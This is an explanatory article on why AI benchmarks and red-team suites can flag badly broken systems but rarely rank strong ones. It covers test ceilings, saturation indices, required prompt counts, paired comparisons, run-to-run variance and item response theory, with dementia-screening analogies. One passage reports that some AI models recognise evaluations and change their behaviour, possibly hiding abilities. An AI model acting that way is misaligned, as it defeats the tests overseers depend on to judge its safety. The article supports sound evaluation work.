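# AI evaluations that detect gross failure but cannot rank competent systems

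## What it means for a test to work only at the low end

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do, how often they fail and whether they are safe to release. Many evaluations reliably detect a broken or weak system but reveal little about which of several capable systems is better or safer. The best systems all score near the top, and the small gaps between them may come from chance, mistakes in the test, or a trait the test was not designed to measure.

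*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers share as a common framework for comparing models. A red-team suite is a collection of attacks, usually prompts, that testers use to try to provoke behaviour the developer has forbidden. Its usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Developers report results from both in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to record its tests and the decision to release it. Some of those results help developers judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies.

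### A dementia screen and its ceiling

A short test for dementia has the same limitation. In the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a health worker asks an older person for the date and the place, then has them remember three words, name a pencil and a watch, and copy a figure. The test has eleven items worth 30 points and takes ten minutes or less, according to *Review of brief cognitive tests for patients with suspected dementia*. An item in any test is one question, task or prompt, and the score is the sum or average of the item results. Doctors commonly treat an MMSE score below 24 as a sign of impairment. At that cutoff, the review reports a sensitivity of 87% (the share of people with dementia who score below 24) and a specificity of 82% (the share of people without dementia who score 24 or higher).

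Mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves a person largely independent, is much harder to see with it. The developers of a more demanding test of the same length, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), gave both tests to 94 people with mild impairment, 93 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 90 healthy people. With a cutoff of 26 on each test, *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, MoCA* (2005) reports these results:

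| | MMSE | MoCA |
|---|---|---|
| People with mild Alzheimer's disease, detected | 78% | 100% |
| People with mild impairment, detected | 18% | 90% |
| Healthy people, correctly passed | 100% | 87% |

The distribution of scores explains the 18%. Trzepacz, Hochstetler and colleagues (2015), in *Relationship between the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and Mini-mental State Examination*, examined 219 healthy people, 299 with mild impairment and 100 with Alzheimer's dementia. On the MMSE, 71.4% of the healthy and mildly impaired people scored between 28 and 30; on the MoCA, 18.1% did. The average MMSE score was 29.1 for the healthy group, 27.8 for the mildly impaired and 20.3 for those with dementia. Someone who knows the date and can copy two pentagons has almost no points left to gain. (The sample probably exaggerates the crowding a little, because the researchers who recruited it admitted people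 to the mild group only with an MMSE score of 24 or more.)

The ceiling of a test is the highest score it can meaningfully give. In AI benchmarks it is often below 100% because some items are faulty. The floor is the lowest meaningful score, where all weak test-takers look alike. Most preschool children would score at the floor of an adult intelligence test. Between the two is the valid range, the span of ability or behaviour in which differences in score reflect real differences in what the test is meant to measure. The MMSE's valid range covers severe and moderate cognitive impairment and ends somewhere within mild impairment.

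A score at a test's ceiling shows a person's minimum ability but not how far above it they are. The mini-NART is a 23-word reading test that doctors use to estimate how able a patient was before an illness, and a full score corresponds to an IQ of 119. *From “Aisle” to “Labile”* advises reading that result as 119 or higher; in its sample of 587 people, 59 had an IQ above 119. Adding items does little to raise the ceiling unless they are hard enough for the people at the top, and the full 50-word version raises it by only about two points.

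Room on the scale doesn't guarantee that a test discriminates, either. In Trzepacz and colleagues' data, the gap between the average scores of healthy and mildly impaired people was 1.2 points on the MMSE and 2.2 on the MoCA, but the scatter within each group grew by at least as much, so the two groups overlapped about as heavily on the harder test. The MoCA had performed better in its developers' study, perhaps because the later sample included earlier and subtler cases. Similarly, a new version of an AI benchmark has gained room if the top models no longer all score 97%, but somebody still has to show that the new differences in score reflect differences in ability.

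### Flagging, clearing a line and ranking

Testers use evaluations for three jobs: flagging systems that fail grossly, checking whether a system meets a fixed threshold (such as a failure rate below 1%), and ranking systems that are all competent.

The valid range a test needs depends on how it is used. For flagging, broken and sound systems have to score far apart, but the sound ones can all score the same. For clearing a line, the valid range has to include the line. If it doesn't, moving the cutoff won't help, because a higher cutoff misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms and adds no information. The review of brief tests reports that, among highly educated people, an MMSE cutoff of 27 detected 69% of dementia cases and correctly cleared 78% of people without dementia. For ranking, the valid range has to cover every system in the comparison, including the best one.

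A test can be excellent at flagging failures and useless for ranking competent systems because of how difficult its items are. An item separates two systems only if one tends to pass it and the other tends to fail. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a formula in which an item's power to discriminate depends on the distance between its difficulty and the ability of the best current models, so items that are far too easy or far too hard contribute nothing. (Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call the resulting precision at each level of ability "test information".) Every sound system passes easy items, so a system that fails them has something wrong with it. But a test made of easy items cannot rank the sound systems, however many items it has.

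A test that works only at the low end is not defective if its purpose is to flag failures. A developer who compresses or retrains a model can run an old, easy benchmark on it overnight and learn that the score has dropped from 97% to 70%. In medicine, *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (Altuna, 2026) observes that most brief cognitive tests were built to find established impairment. It defends their continued use for rapid triage but insists that any new digital test must specify its intended use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks for language models, likewise notes that crowding at the top is not always bad, because if the benchmark was valid, the task may simply be solved.

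Even a test used only to flag failure needs to be checked in the population where it is used. Tortora, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *MMSE in primary care practice*, studied 390 older people in northern Portugal, most with four years of schooling or less. The MMSE flagged all 14 severe cases and 66 of 75 moderate ones, but only 96 of 301 mild ones, which is the expected pattern. Yet of the 71 people it flagged who had a recorded diagnosis, 34 had no diagnosis of dementia. Low scores can have causes other than the one the tester is looking for. For example, an AI model may fail a whole benchmark because the scoring program cannot parse the format of its answers.

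Problems usually start when people use a test's results for a different purpose. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes benchmarks as inherently built to compare systems. As models improve, a benchmark loses its ability to rank them and can only flag gross failures, but people often cite it as they did before. Red teaming has shifted in the opposite direction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that testers traditionally used it to discover vulnerabilities and now increasingly use its success rates to argue that one system is safer than another, often without adequate support. One successful attack is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, but comparing two systems' success rates requires far more evidence.

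### How many prompts each job takes

Suppose a tester gives the same number of independent prompts, n, to each of two models whose true failure rates are p₁ and p₂. The tester adopts two conventional standards. At 5% significance, two equally good models will produce a false announcement of a difference in 5% of comparisons. At 80% power, a real difference of the stated size will come to light in 80% of them. The standard approximation for the number of prompts per model is

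n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level (two-sided, so that either model may turn out worse) and 0.84 from the power. The bracket measures the chance variation in the two scores, and the denominator is the square of the gap.

Suppose a broken model fails 20% of the time and a sound one fails 1%. The bracket is 0.16 + 0.0099 = 0.1699, the squared gap is 0.19² = 0.0361, and n is about 37. The approximation is rough here because the sound model will average less than one failure in 37 prompts. An exact test would need somewhat more prompts, but the work would still take only an afternoon.

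Suppose two sound models fail 0.2% and 0.1% of the time. The second fails half as often, which matters a good deal to a company answering millions of requests. The bracket shrinks to about 0.003, but the squared gap shrinks to 0.000001, so n rises to about 23,500 prompts per model, more than 600 times as many. When one rate is half the other and both are small, the formula reduces to roughly 47 divided by the larger rate, so halving both rates again doubles the number of prompts needed.

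With 500 prompts per model, the less safe model fails once on average and the safer one 0.5 times. The safer model has fewer failures in only about 47% of such comparisons, the same number in about 35%, and more in about 18%.

Testing whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit falls between these extremes, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 of 299 independent prompts, so 299 answers without a failure are decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts.

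| Job | Worked case | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | 20% against 1% | about 37 per model |
| Clearing a line | below 1%, no failures seen | 299 |
| Clearing a line | below 0.1%, no failures seen | about 3,000 |
| Ranking | 1% against 0.5% | about 4,670 per model |
| Ranking | 0.2% against 0.1% | about 23,500 per model |

However, the clean-sheet rule often rejects models that are well under the 1% line. A model that fails 0.5% of the time will produce at least one failure in 299 prompts about 78% of the time. To pass such models, a tester has to allow a few failures and use more prompts.

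Most existing suites are large enough only for the coarser jobs. Of the eight that Kaur examined, seven have the 299 prompts needed to check for a 1% failure rate, but none has 80% power to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. AdvBench, one of the eight, has 520 harmful requests and 22.6% power. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, tend to be even smaller because each run costs more. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often computer-using agents leak private information, reports that at 80% power its main set of 117 tasks can detect differences of 11.7 percentage points or more, and its 50-task deployment study can detect differences of 17.2 points or more. Tests of that size can expose a careless agent but are far too coarse to choose between two careful ones.

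When failures are very rare, testers may have none to compare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a setting in which 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, "but zero is not a rate". Zero failures in 2,000 runs puts the failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, so two models with no observed failures could still have true failure rates that differ tenfold.

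Chance variation in a benchmark score is largest in the middle of the scale and smallest at its ends, so a gap of one percentage point takes fewer items to confirm near the top. Distinguishing 98% from 99% accuracy takes about 2,300 items per model, compared with about 39,000 for distinguishing 50% from 51%. Models near the ceiling are still hard to rank because the gaps between them shrink faster than the noise does.

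### Four ways a test fails among capable systems

Adding prompts reduces only chance error. A test may also fail to rank strong systems because scores have too little room to differ near the maximum, some items are faulty, the score is only weakly related to what the test is meant to measure, or the systems recognise that they are being tested.

The MMSE leaves high scorers too little room to improve. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) reports the same problem in a set of 47 planning tasks, which tested whether a model plans better for a user when the prompt includes worked examples of that user's past choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the examples raised scores by 0.094 for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three models, 0.029 for GPT-4o and 0.002 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks without the examples, so there was little room for a benefit to show. Strong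 models may not need the examples, but this result can't establish that. *SimGuide* classes effects below the detection threshold as unresolved, not absent. The calculated detection thresholds were smallest for Claude because scores that are nearly all perfect hardly vary, so the test looked most precise for the model whose improvement it was least able to measure.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. They used an index that compares the gap between the top scores with the uncertainty in that gap, and found that nearly half of their 60 benchmarks were saturated. When the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the result is called stagnation, and it comes from noise, flaws in the benchmark, or a limit that all current models share. A tie at the top of a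 saturated benchmark is not evidence that the tied systems are equal, because the test has too little room above their scores to show a difference.

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly, and the scores alone don't reveal this. If the answer key is wrong for 3 questions in 100, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that scores 99% has matched some of the key's errors, possibly because it saw the published answers in training. A tester therefore has to inspect the questions that strong systems still get wrong before attributing differences between top scores to ability.

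*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as whether a measure captures the attribute it is meant to capture, and distinguishes it from reliability, which is only consistency of results. A test's scores can track that attribute across a whole population but less closely among the best. The MMSE and the MoCA are both meant to measure general cognitive function, but Trzepacz and colleagues found that their scores correlated at 0.86 among people with dementia and at 0.43 among healthy people. Part of such a drop is range restriction, the weakening of any correlation when only a narrow band of cases is included. The same can happen when a benchmark that separates small models from large ones is used to choose among the large ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests validity for 56 benchmarks by checking whether those that supposedly measure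 the same concept rank models alike, after excluding four that barely separated the models. Evidence of validity from a broad mix of systems therefore does not carry over to the top few, and a tester needs an outside measure for them.

Some AI models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's announcement of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Dementia screening has no equivalent problem, because patients know they are being tested and gain little from knowing. This evaluation awareness most undermines tests of conduct, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or deceives its users, and tests in which a model might gain by hiding an ability. Telling a test from real use is itself a skill, so the problem probably affects results for strong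 models more than for weak ones. If a model recognises the test, a clean score is evidence of how it behaves when tested, and adding more prompts that are just as recognisable only measures that behaviour more precisely.

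## Checking whether the top scores differ by more than noise

Anyone judging a test can start by estimating how far chance could have moved each of the five highest scores on its leaderboard. If the gap between first and fifth is no bigger than that, the published order of those five models is close to arbitrary.

The chance part of a score is its standard error, roughly the amount by which the score would shift if the tester had drawn a different set of items of the same kind. On a pass-or-fail test with n items, a score s (written as a fraction) has a standard error of

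√(s(1 − s) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. On 500 items, a score of 95% has an interval from about 93% to 97%, and a score of 92% has one from about 90% to 94%. These intervals overlap, and people often take an overlap to mean a tie. But two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, because the standard error of the gap is smaller than the two separate errors added together.

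### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues turned this check into an index from 0 to 1. They compare the first model with the fifth because a shorter list gave unstable results and a longer one would mix current models with outdated ones. The calculation needs only the number of items n, the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅.

It starts by shrinking the number of items to an "effective" number:

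n_eff = n^α, with α between 0 and 1 (the default is 0.5)

The standard error of the gap between first and fifth is then

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a signal-to-noise ratio, R, which the last step converts into the index, S:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues label values of S below 0.01 very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

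Suppose a test has 500 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. The sum in the square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and the gap is 0.03. The rest depends on α:

| α | Effective items | SE of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1 | 500 | 1.6 points | 1.93 | 0.02 | low |

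The same five models on the same test can therefore fall into three different categories. Only α = 1 gives the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and at α = 1 the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. That choice is reasonable for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, but it treats 500 items as carrying only as much information as about 22, and nobody has measured whether they do.

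The paper's sensitivity analysis shows that the categories depend heavily on the settings. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) in the same category. Changing it to 0 left 23.3%, and using the top three models instead of five left 48.3%. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The index is therefore useful for ordering a set of benchmarks by saturation, but the category it assigns to any one of them deserves little weight.

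The index is also not a significance test. If five models are equally good and their chance errors are independent, their highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average. At α = 1, that gives S of about 0.07, so equally good models would usually get the label "low saturation". At α = 0.5, the index errs in the opposite direction on large tests. With 10,000 items and scores of 95% and 93%, the gap is about six ordinary standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, yet S is 0.70 and the label is "high".

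For a decision about one test, it's better to use R with α = 1 and a cutoff stricter than 1.96. Among five equal models, the gap between first and fifth exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time, because the tester picked the extremes. A cutoff of about 2.7 reduces that to 5%. The worked example, at 1.93, is below both cutoffs.

### Ties near the ceiling and ties below it

The formula for S doesn't account for how close the scores are to the maximum. Five models scoring between 38% and 40% can produce the same S as five scoring between 96% and 98%, so the tester has to check the score level separately to tell saturation from stagnation. Harder items may separate models that are tied near the maximum, but when models are tied well below it, the tester first has to find out why.

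In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of benchmarks and found both patterns. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, but all but one of these still had a high index. Majumdar argues that no model can get full marks on a writing task because the best answer depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit noisy grading.

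GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is clearly saturated. The top five scores in the results table of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, range from 93.7% to 96.0%. That gap is only 1.0 ordinary standard errors, and S at the default setting is 0.93.

Stagnation can end, and Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example. Models clustered below the ceiling on it until new kinds of model broke through. In OpenAI's table, five models now score between 97.5% and 98.5%, so they are tied again, this time at the top. If each model were tested on a separate sample, it would take about 1,500 puzzles to make a one-point gap at that level statistically significant.

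### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Developers cite most of the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied. The team found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five of the reports, used only text and had a reasonably current leaderboard. They also added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. At the default settings, 29 of the final 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

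Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. This difference by age was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the number of items, so the same scores give a lower index on a longer test. Scores of 95% and 92% give S = 0.85 on 500 items, 0.59 on 5,000 and 0.19 on 50,000. More items do make small gaps easier to confirm, but the finding doesn't show that a longer test leaves strong models more room to improve.

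The most quoted result concerns private test sets, which developers keep secret so that models can't be trained on the answers. Akhtar and colleagues found that they gave no detectable protection against saturation, and concluded that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone, which seems right. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a simple count could not have established a difference at the 5% level, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Private test sets might slow saturation by a useful amount, but the study included too few of them to detect it.

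Switching from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers made no visible difference either, and the groups (28 and 31) were large enough for a meaningful comparison. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one of the two examples, which shows how quickly a leaderboard snapshot goes out of date.

### Counting models above a fixed line

Some studies define saturation more crudely. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, call a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. They tested 41 fairly small, freely downloadable models on eight datasets for intent classification, in which a system matches a request such as "set an alarm for 7am" to one of a fixed list of actions. The models received no worked examples.

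On SNIPS, a dataset with only seven possible intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on it but averaged 0.208 across all the datasets, where the best model averaged 0.660. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 85.2% on SNIPS and averaged 0.220. Most saturated tests can still flag gross failure, but SNIPS cannot, because a model that is nearly useless on realistic requests can score well on it.

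The 80% rule detected this problem, and the saturation index would not have, because it uses only the top five models. But the rule is a poor check on the top of the table. Its result depends on which models are included, so adding twenty weak ones could make a saturated benchmark look unsaturated. It also doesn't test whether the leading models differ. On MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 intents, no model reached 80%, so the benchmark counts as unsaturated. Yet Ganesh and colleagues compared the top five models in pairs on 500 requests and found no significant difference in any of the ten comparisons, which makes MASSIVE a case of stagnation for these models.

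### Comparing models item by item

Those ten comparisons used a paired method, which usually gives more precision from the same data. Two models on a leaderboard have normally answered the same items, and some items are hard for both. Treating the two scores as independent ignores this shared difficulty.

Let b be the number of items that only model A passes and c the number that only model B passes. The gap between their scores is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

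√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Items that both models pass or both fail drop out, except through n. Take the 500-item test again, with model A at 95% (25 failures) and model B at 92% (40 failures). The totals don't reveal how far the failures overlap, and the overlap decides the result:

| Items both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | SE of the gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (about what unrelated failures would give) | 38 | 23 | 1.56 points | 1.9 |
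| 20 | 20 | 5 | 0.99 points | 3.0 |

Ganesh and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split of 20 to 5 or worse would happen by chance about 4 times in 1,000, and a split of 38 to 23 or worse about 7 times in 100. So if the failures overlap heavily, the three-point gap is unlikely to be noise even though the confidence intervals overlap, and pairing the results helps as much as making the evaluation two and a half times as long.

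A tester needs item-by-item results to do a paired analysis, and leaderboards often leave them out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish the paired differences between models, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. Wang later found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

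Published error bars are also often too narrow. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or put one question in several wordings, and a model that gets one wrong tends to get the related ones wrong too. If 500 questions come in 50 groups of ten, and a model always passes or fails a whole group together, the test contains only 50 independent results, and the true standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the one calculated as if all 500 were independent. This is an extreme case, but *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites Miller for corrected errors more than three times the usual ones. Treating each group as the unit when calculating the standard error corrects the problem.

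### Running the same model twice

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same items from one run to the next. The formulas above only partly account for this variation. A model with a 50% chance of passing each item and a model that always passes the same half of the items both score about 50%, but only the first model's score varies between runs.

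The effect is largest for agents, because one early choice can send a long task in a different direction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, from three models in two set-ups. A model's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on which single run a researcher picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness. Papers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run, and some of those improvements are probably noise.

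How many runs would settle it? With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power) require

2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / gap)²

runs of each system. That comes to about 9 runs for a two-point gap and about 35 for a one-point gap, which agrees with the 9 and 36 that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites from a power analysis of the same benchmark.

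Some test items vary more than others from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times. Its score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so two single runs could differ by two points. Of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. Scores also vary more on small tests. When *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated its evaluations of a trained agent, most scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a 50-task finance test changed by about 11.

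Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of items. A tester who runs 50 tasks a hundred times will know very precisely how a model does on those tasks but still know little about how it would do on 50 others.

Researchers sometimes use repeated runs to report a different quantity, pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is never lower than the average single-run score and is often much higher, so comparing one model's pass@10 with another's single-run score is misleading.

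### FrontierMath Tier 4, from floor to ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It began with 50 problems, two of them public, and the top scores rose from the bottom of its range to the top in fourteen months. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that just after the test's launch in July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% (three of 48 problems) and most leading models scored zero. The test could not rank the models that scored zero.

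The early record scores depended on very few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of three expensive models, put GPT-5 Pro first with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but reported that the lead was not statistically significant. A second run of GPT-5 Pro also solved six problems, only four of which it had solved in the first run. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, with a standard error of 6 points, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

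Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a best score of 38%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems, so Epoch AI checked whether OpenAI's model did better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen. Leaked answers would have raised the score on the 28 problems, not lowered it, and with so few problems even a 30-point gap was not statistically significant.

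Epoch AI released a revised version in June 2026 after an audit. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, again with two public, so each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 percentage points. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41, and also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The claim that AI has now solved every problem counts a problem as solved if any model solved it in any run.

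The saturation index gives a different result from that verdict. OpenAI's table gives the top five scores as 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. The gap from first to fifth is 3.3 ordinary standard errors, comfortably above the 2.7 cutoff, and S at the default setting is 0.18. That is low because the index measures how far apart existing models are, and these are well spread. Epoch AI's verdict is about the room left for the next model, which could beat the top score by only one problem.

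Even among the existing five, the scores only weakly support the table's order. Astra beat the two models in joint second place by four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem they solved and four more, which is the most favourable case for it, a paired test gives p = 0.125. One of those two models, Claude Fable 5, has 87.8% in OpenAI's table and 90.2% in 量子位's account, a difference of one problem. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort setting, and taking the best of several results raises scores a little.

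The same arithmetic gives the upper limit of the range in which the tier can rank models. A future model that solved all 41 problems in a single run would differ significantly, at the 5% level, only from models that missed at least six (a score of 85% or less). *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a harder successor made up of 68 unsolved problems. Scores on it are again near zero, with Astra solving two problems and the other four models none.

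## Finding the range from the difficulty of the items

The saturation index shows whether existing models differ by more than noise, but it can't show where on the scale a test can separate models, because it uses only their total scores. To find that range, a tester needs to know each item's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates both from a table of which models passed which items.

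### The curve of a single item

Call a model's ability θ. The most common version of the theory gives the probability that the model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If a is 1, a model passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above b, 88% at two units above, and 98.2% at four. The item curve, which plots P against ability, is S-shaped, with a steep middle and nearly flat ends.

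Some versions add two more numbers:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a very weak model passes, which is about 0.25 for a question with four options. The upper limit, d, is the chance that a very strong model passes. It is below 1 if the question is so ambiguous that even the best models sometimes miss the expected answer.

"Ability" can mean a tendency rather than a skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted these curves to eight safety benchmarks. On most of them, passing meant refusing a harmful request, so high ability meant a strong tendency to refuse.

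Software estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best fit the observed passes and failures. This step is called calibration. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts often set the average ability of the models used in calibration to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that group's average. Results from separate calibrations can be compared only if the calibrations share some models or items.

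### Information and standard error

An item tells a tester most about a model when the result could go either way. Fisher information, the standard measure of this, is a²P(1 − P) for an item with no guessing and no upper limit. It peaks at a²/4, where the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, and falls towards zero on both sides. Adding up the information from all the items at each level of ability gives the test information curve. The standard error of an ability estimate follows directly from it:

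SE = 1 / √(test information)

Suppose a test has 50 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. At ability 0, each item contributes 0.25 to the test information, so the total is 12.5 and the standard error is 0.28. At ability 4, each item contributes 0.018, and the standard error rises to 1.06.

| Ability | Expected score | Test information | Standard error | Score of a model half a unit better |
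|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5 | 0.28 | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 5.2 | 0.44 | 92% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.88 | 1.06 | 98.9% |

The same half-unit gap in ability changes the score by 12 percentage points in the middle of the scale but by only 0.7 points near the top, which is about a third of one item on a 50-item test. Between ability 0 and ability 4, the noise in the score shrinks by a factor of nearly 4, but the score difference shrinks by a factor of more than 17. A tester would need about 700 items of difficulty 0 to measure a model at ability 4 as precisely as 50 items of difficulty 4 would.

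Guessing and upper limits reduce the information further. A guessing rate of 0.25 removes 40% of an item's information at its own difficulty. An upper limit of 0.95 hardly matters at that point, but for a model four units above it, the limit removes about three quarters of the little information the item would otherwise give. A few ambiguous questions therefore do the most damage when the models are strong.

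### Reading the valid range off the curve

The tester must first decide how small a gap in ability the test needs to detect. If two models are about equally able, the gap between their estimates has a standard error √2 times that of either estimate, so the gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) times the standard error of a single estimate. Detecting a gap of one unit therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.36 for each estimate. In the 50-item example, the standard error stays below that limit for abilities between about −1.45 and 1.45, so the valid range for one-unit gaps corresponds to scores between 19% and 81%.

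Those percentages would differ for a test with harder or more varied items. At the limit, a true one-unit gap also has only about an even chance of reaching significance. The usual 80% power requires a standard error of 0.25 or less, which takes at least 63 items of this kind, even at the point on the scale where they measure most precisely.

The last step is to place the current models on the same axis. If the best five have abilities between 3 and 4, this test cannot rank them, even if their scores differ.

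### Concentrating or spreading the items

The items in a pass/fail test should all be close to the cut score in difficulty, while the items in a ranking test should cover the models' full range of ability. The table compares two 50-item tests in which every item has discrimination 1. One test has every item at difficulty 0, and the other has items spaced evenly from −4 to 4.

| Ability | Smallest significant gap, items at 0 | Smallest significant gap, items spread |
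|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 units | 1.1 units |
| 2 | 1.2 units | 1.2 units |
| 4 | 2.9 units | 1.6 units |

If the cut score is at ability 0, the concentrated test misclassifies a model half a unit from the cut score about 4% of the time, and the spread test does so about 11% of the time. The spread test is much better for ranking models at ability 4, though it would need about 120 items to detect one-unit gaps there.

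Concentrating items helps only if their difficulty is near the line. Suppose a developer sets the line at ability 3 but keeps the 50 items of difficulty 0. The nearest cutoff is 48 correct answers. A model half a unit above the line then fails about 18% of the time, and a model half a unit below it passes about 26% of the time. Moving the cutoff to 47 or 49 would reduce one error and increase the other.

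### Where existing benchmarks have their items

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-number version of the item curve to 12 models' results on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Its method, PSN-IRT, trains one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the items' properties. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Nearly all the items were therefore at least two units too easy for the models people most wanted to compare.

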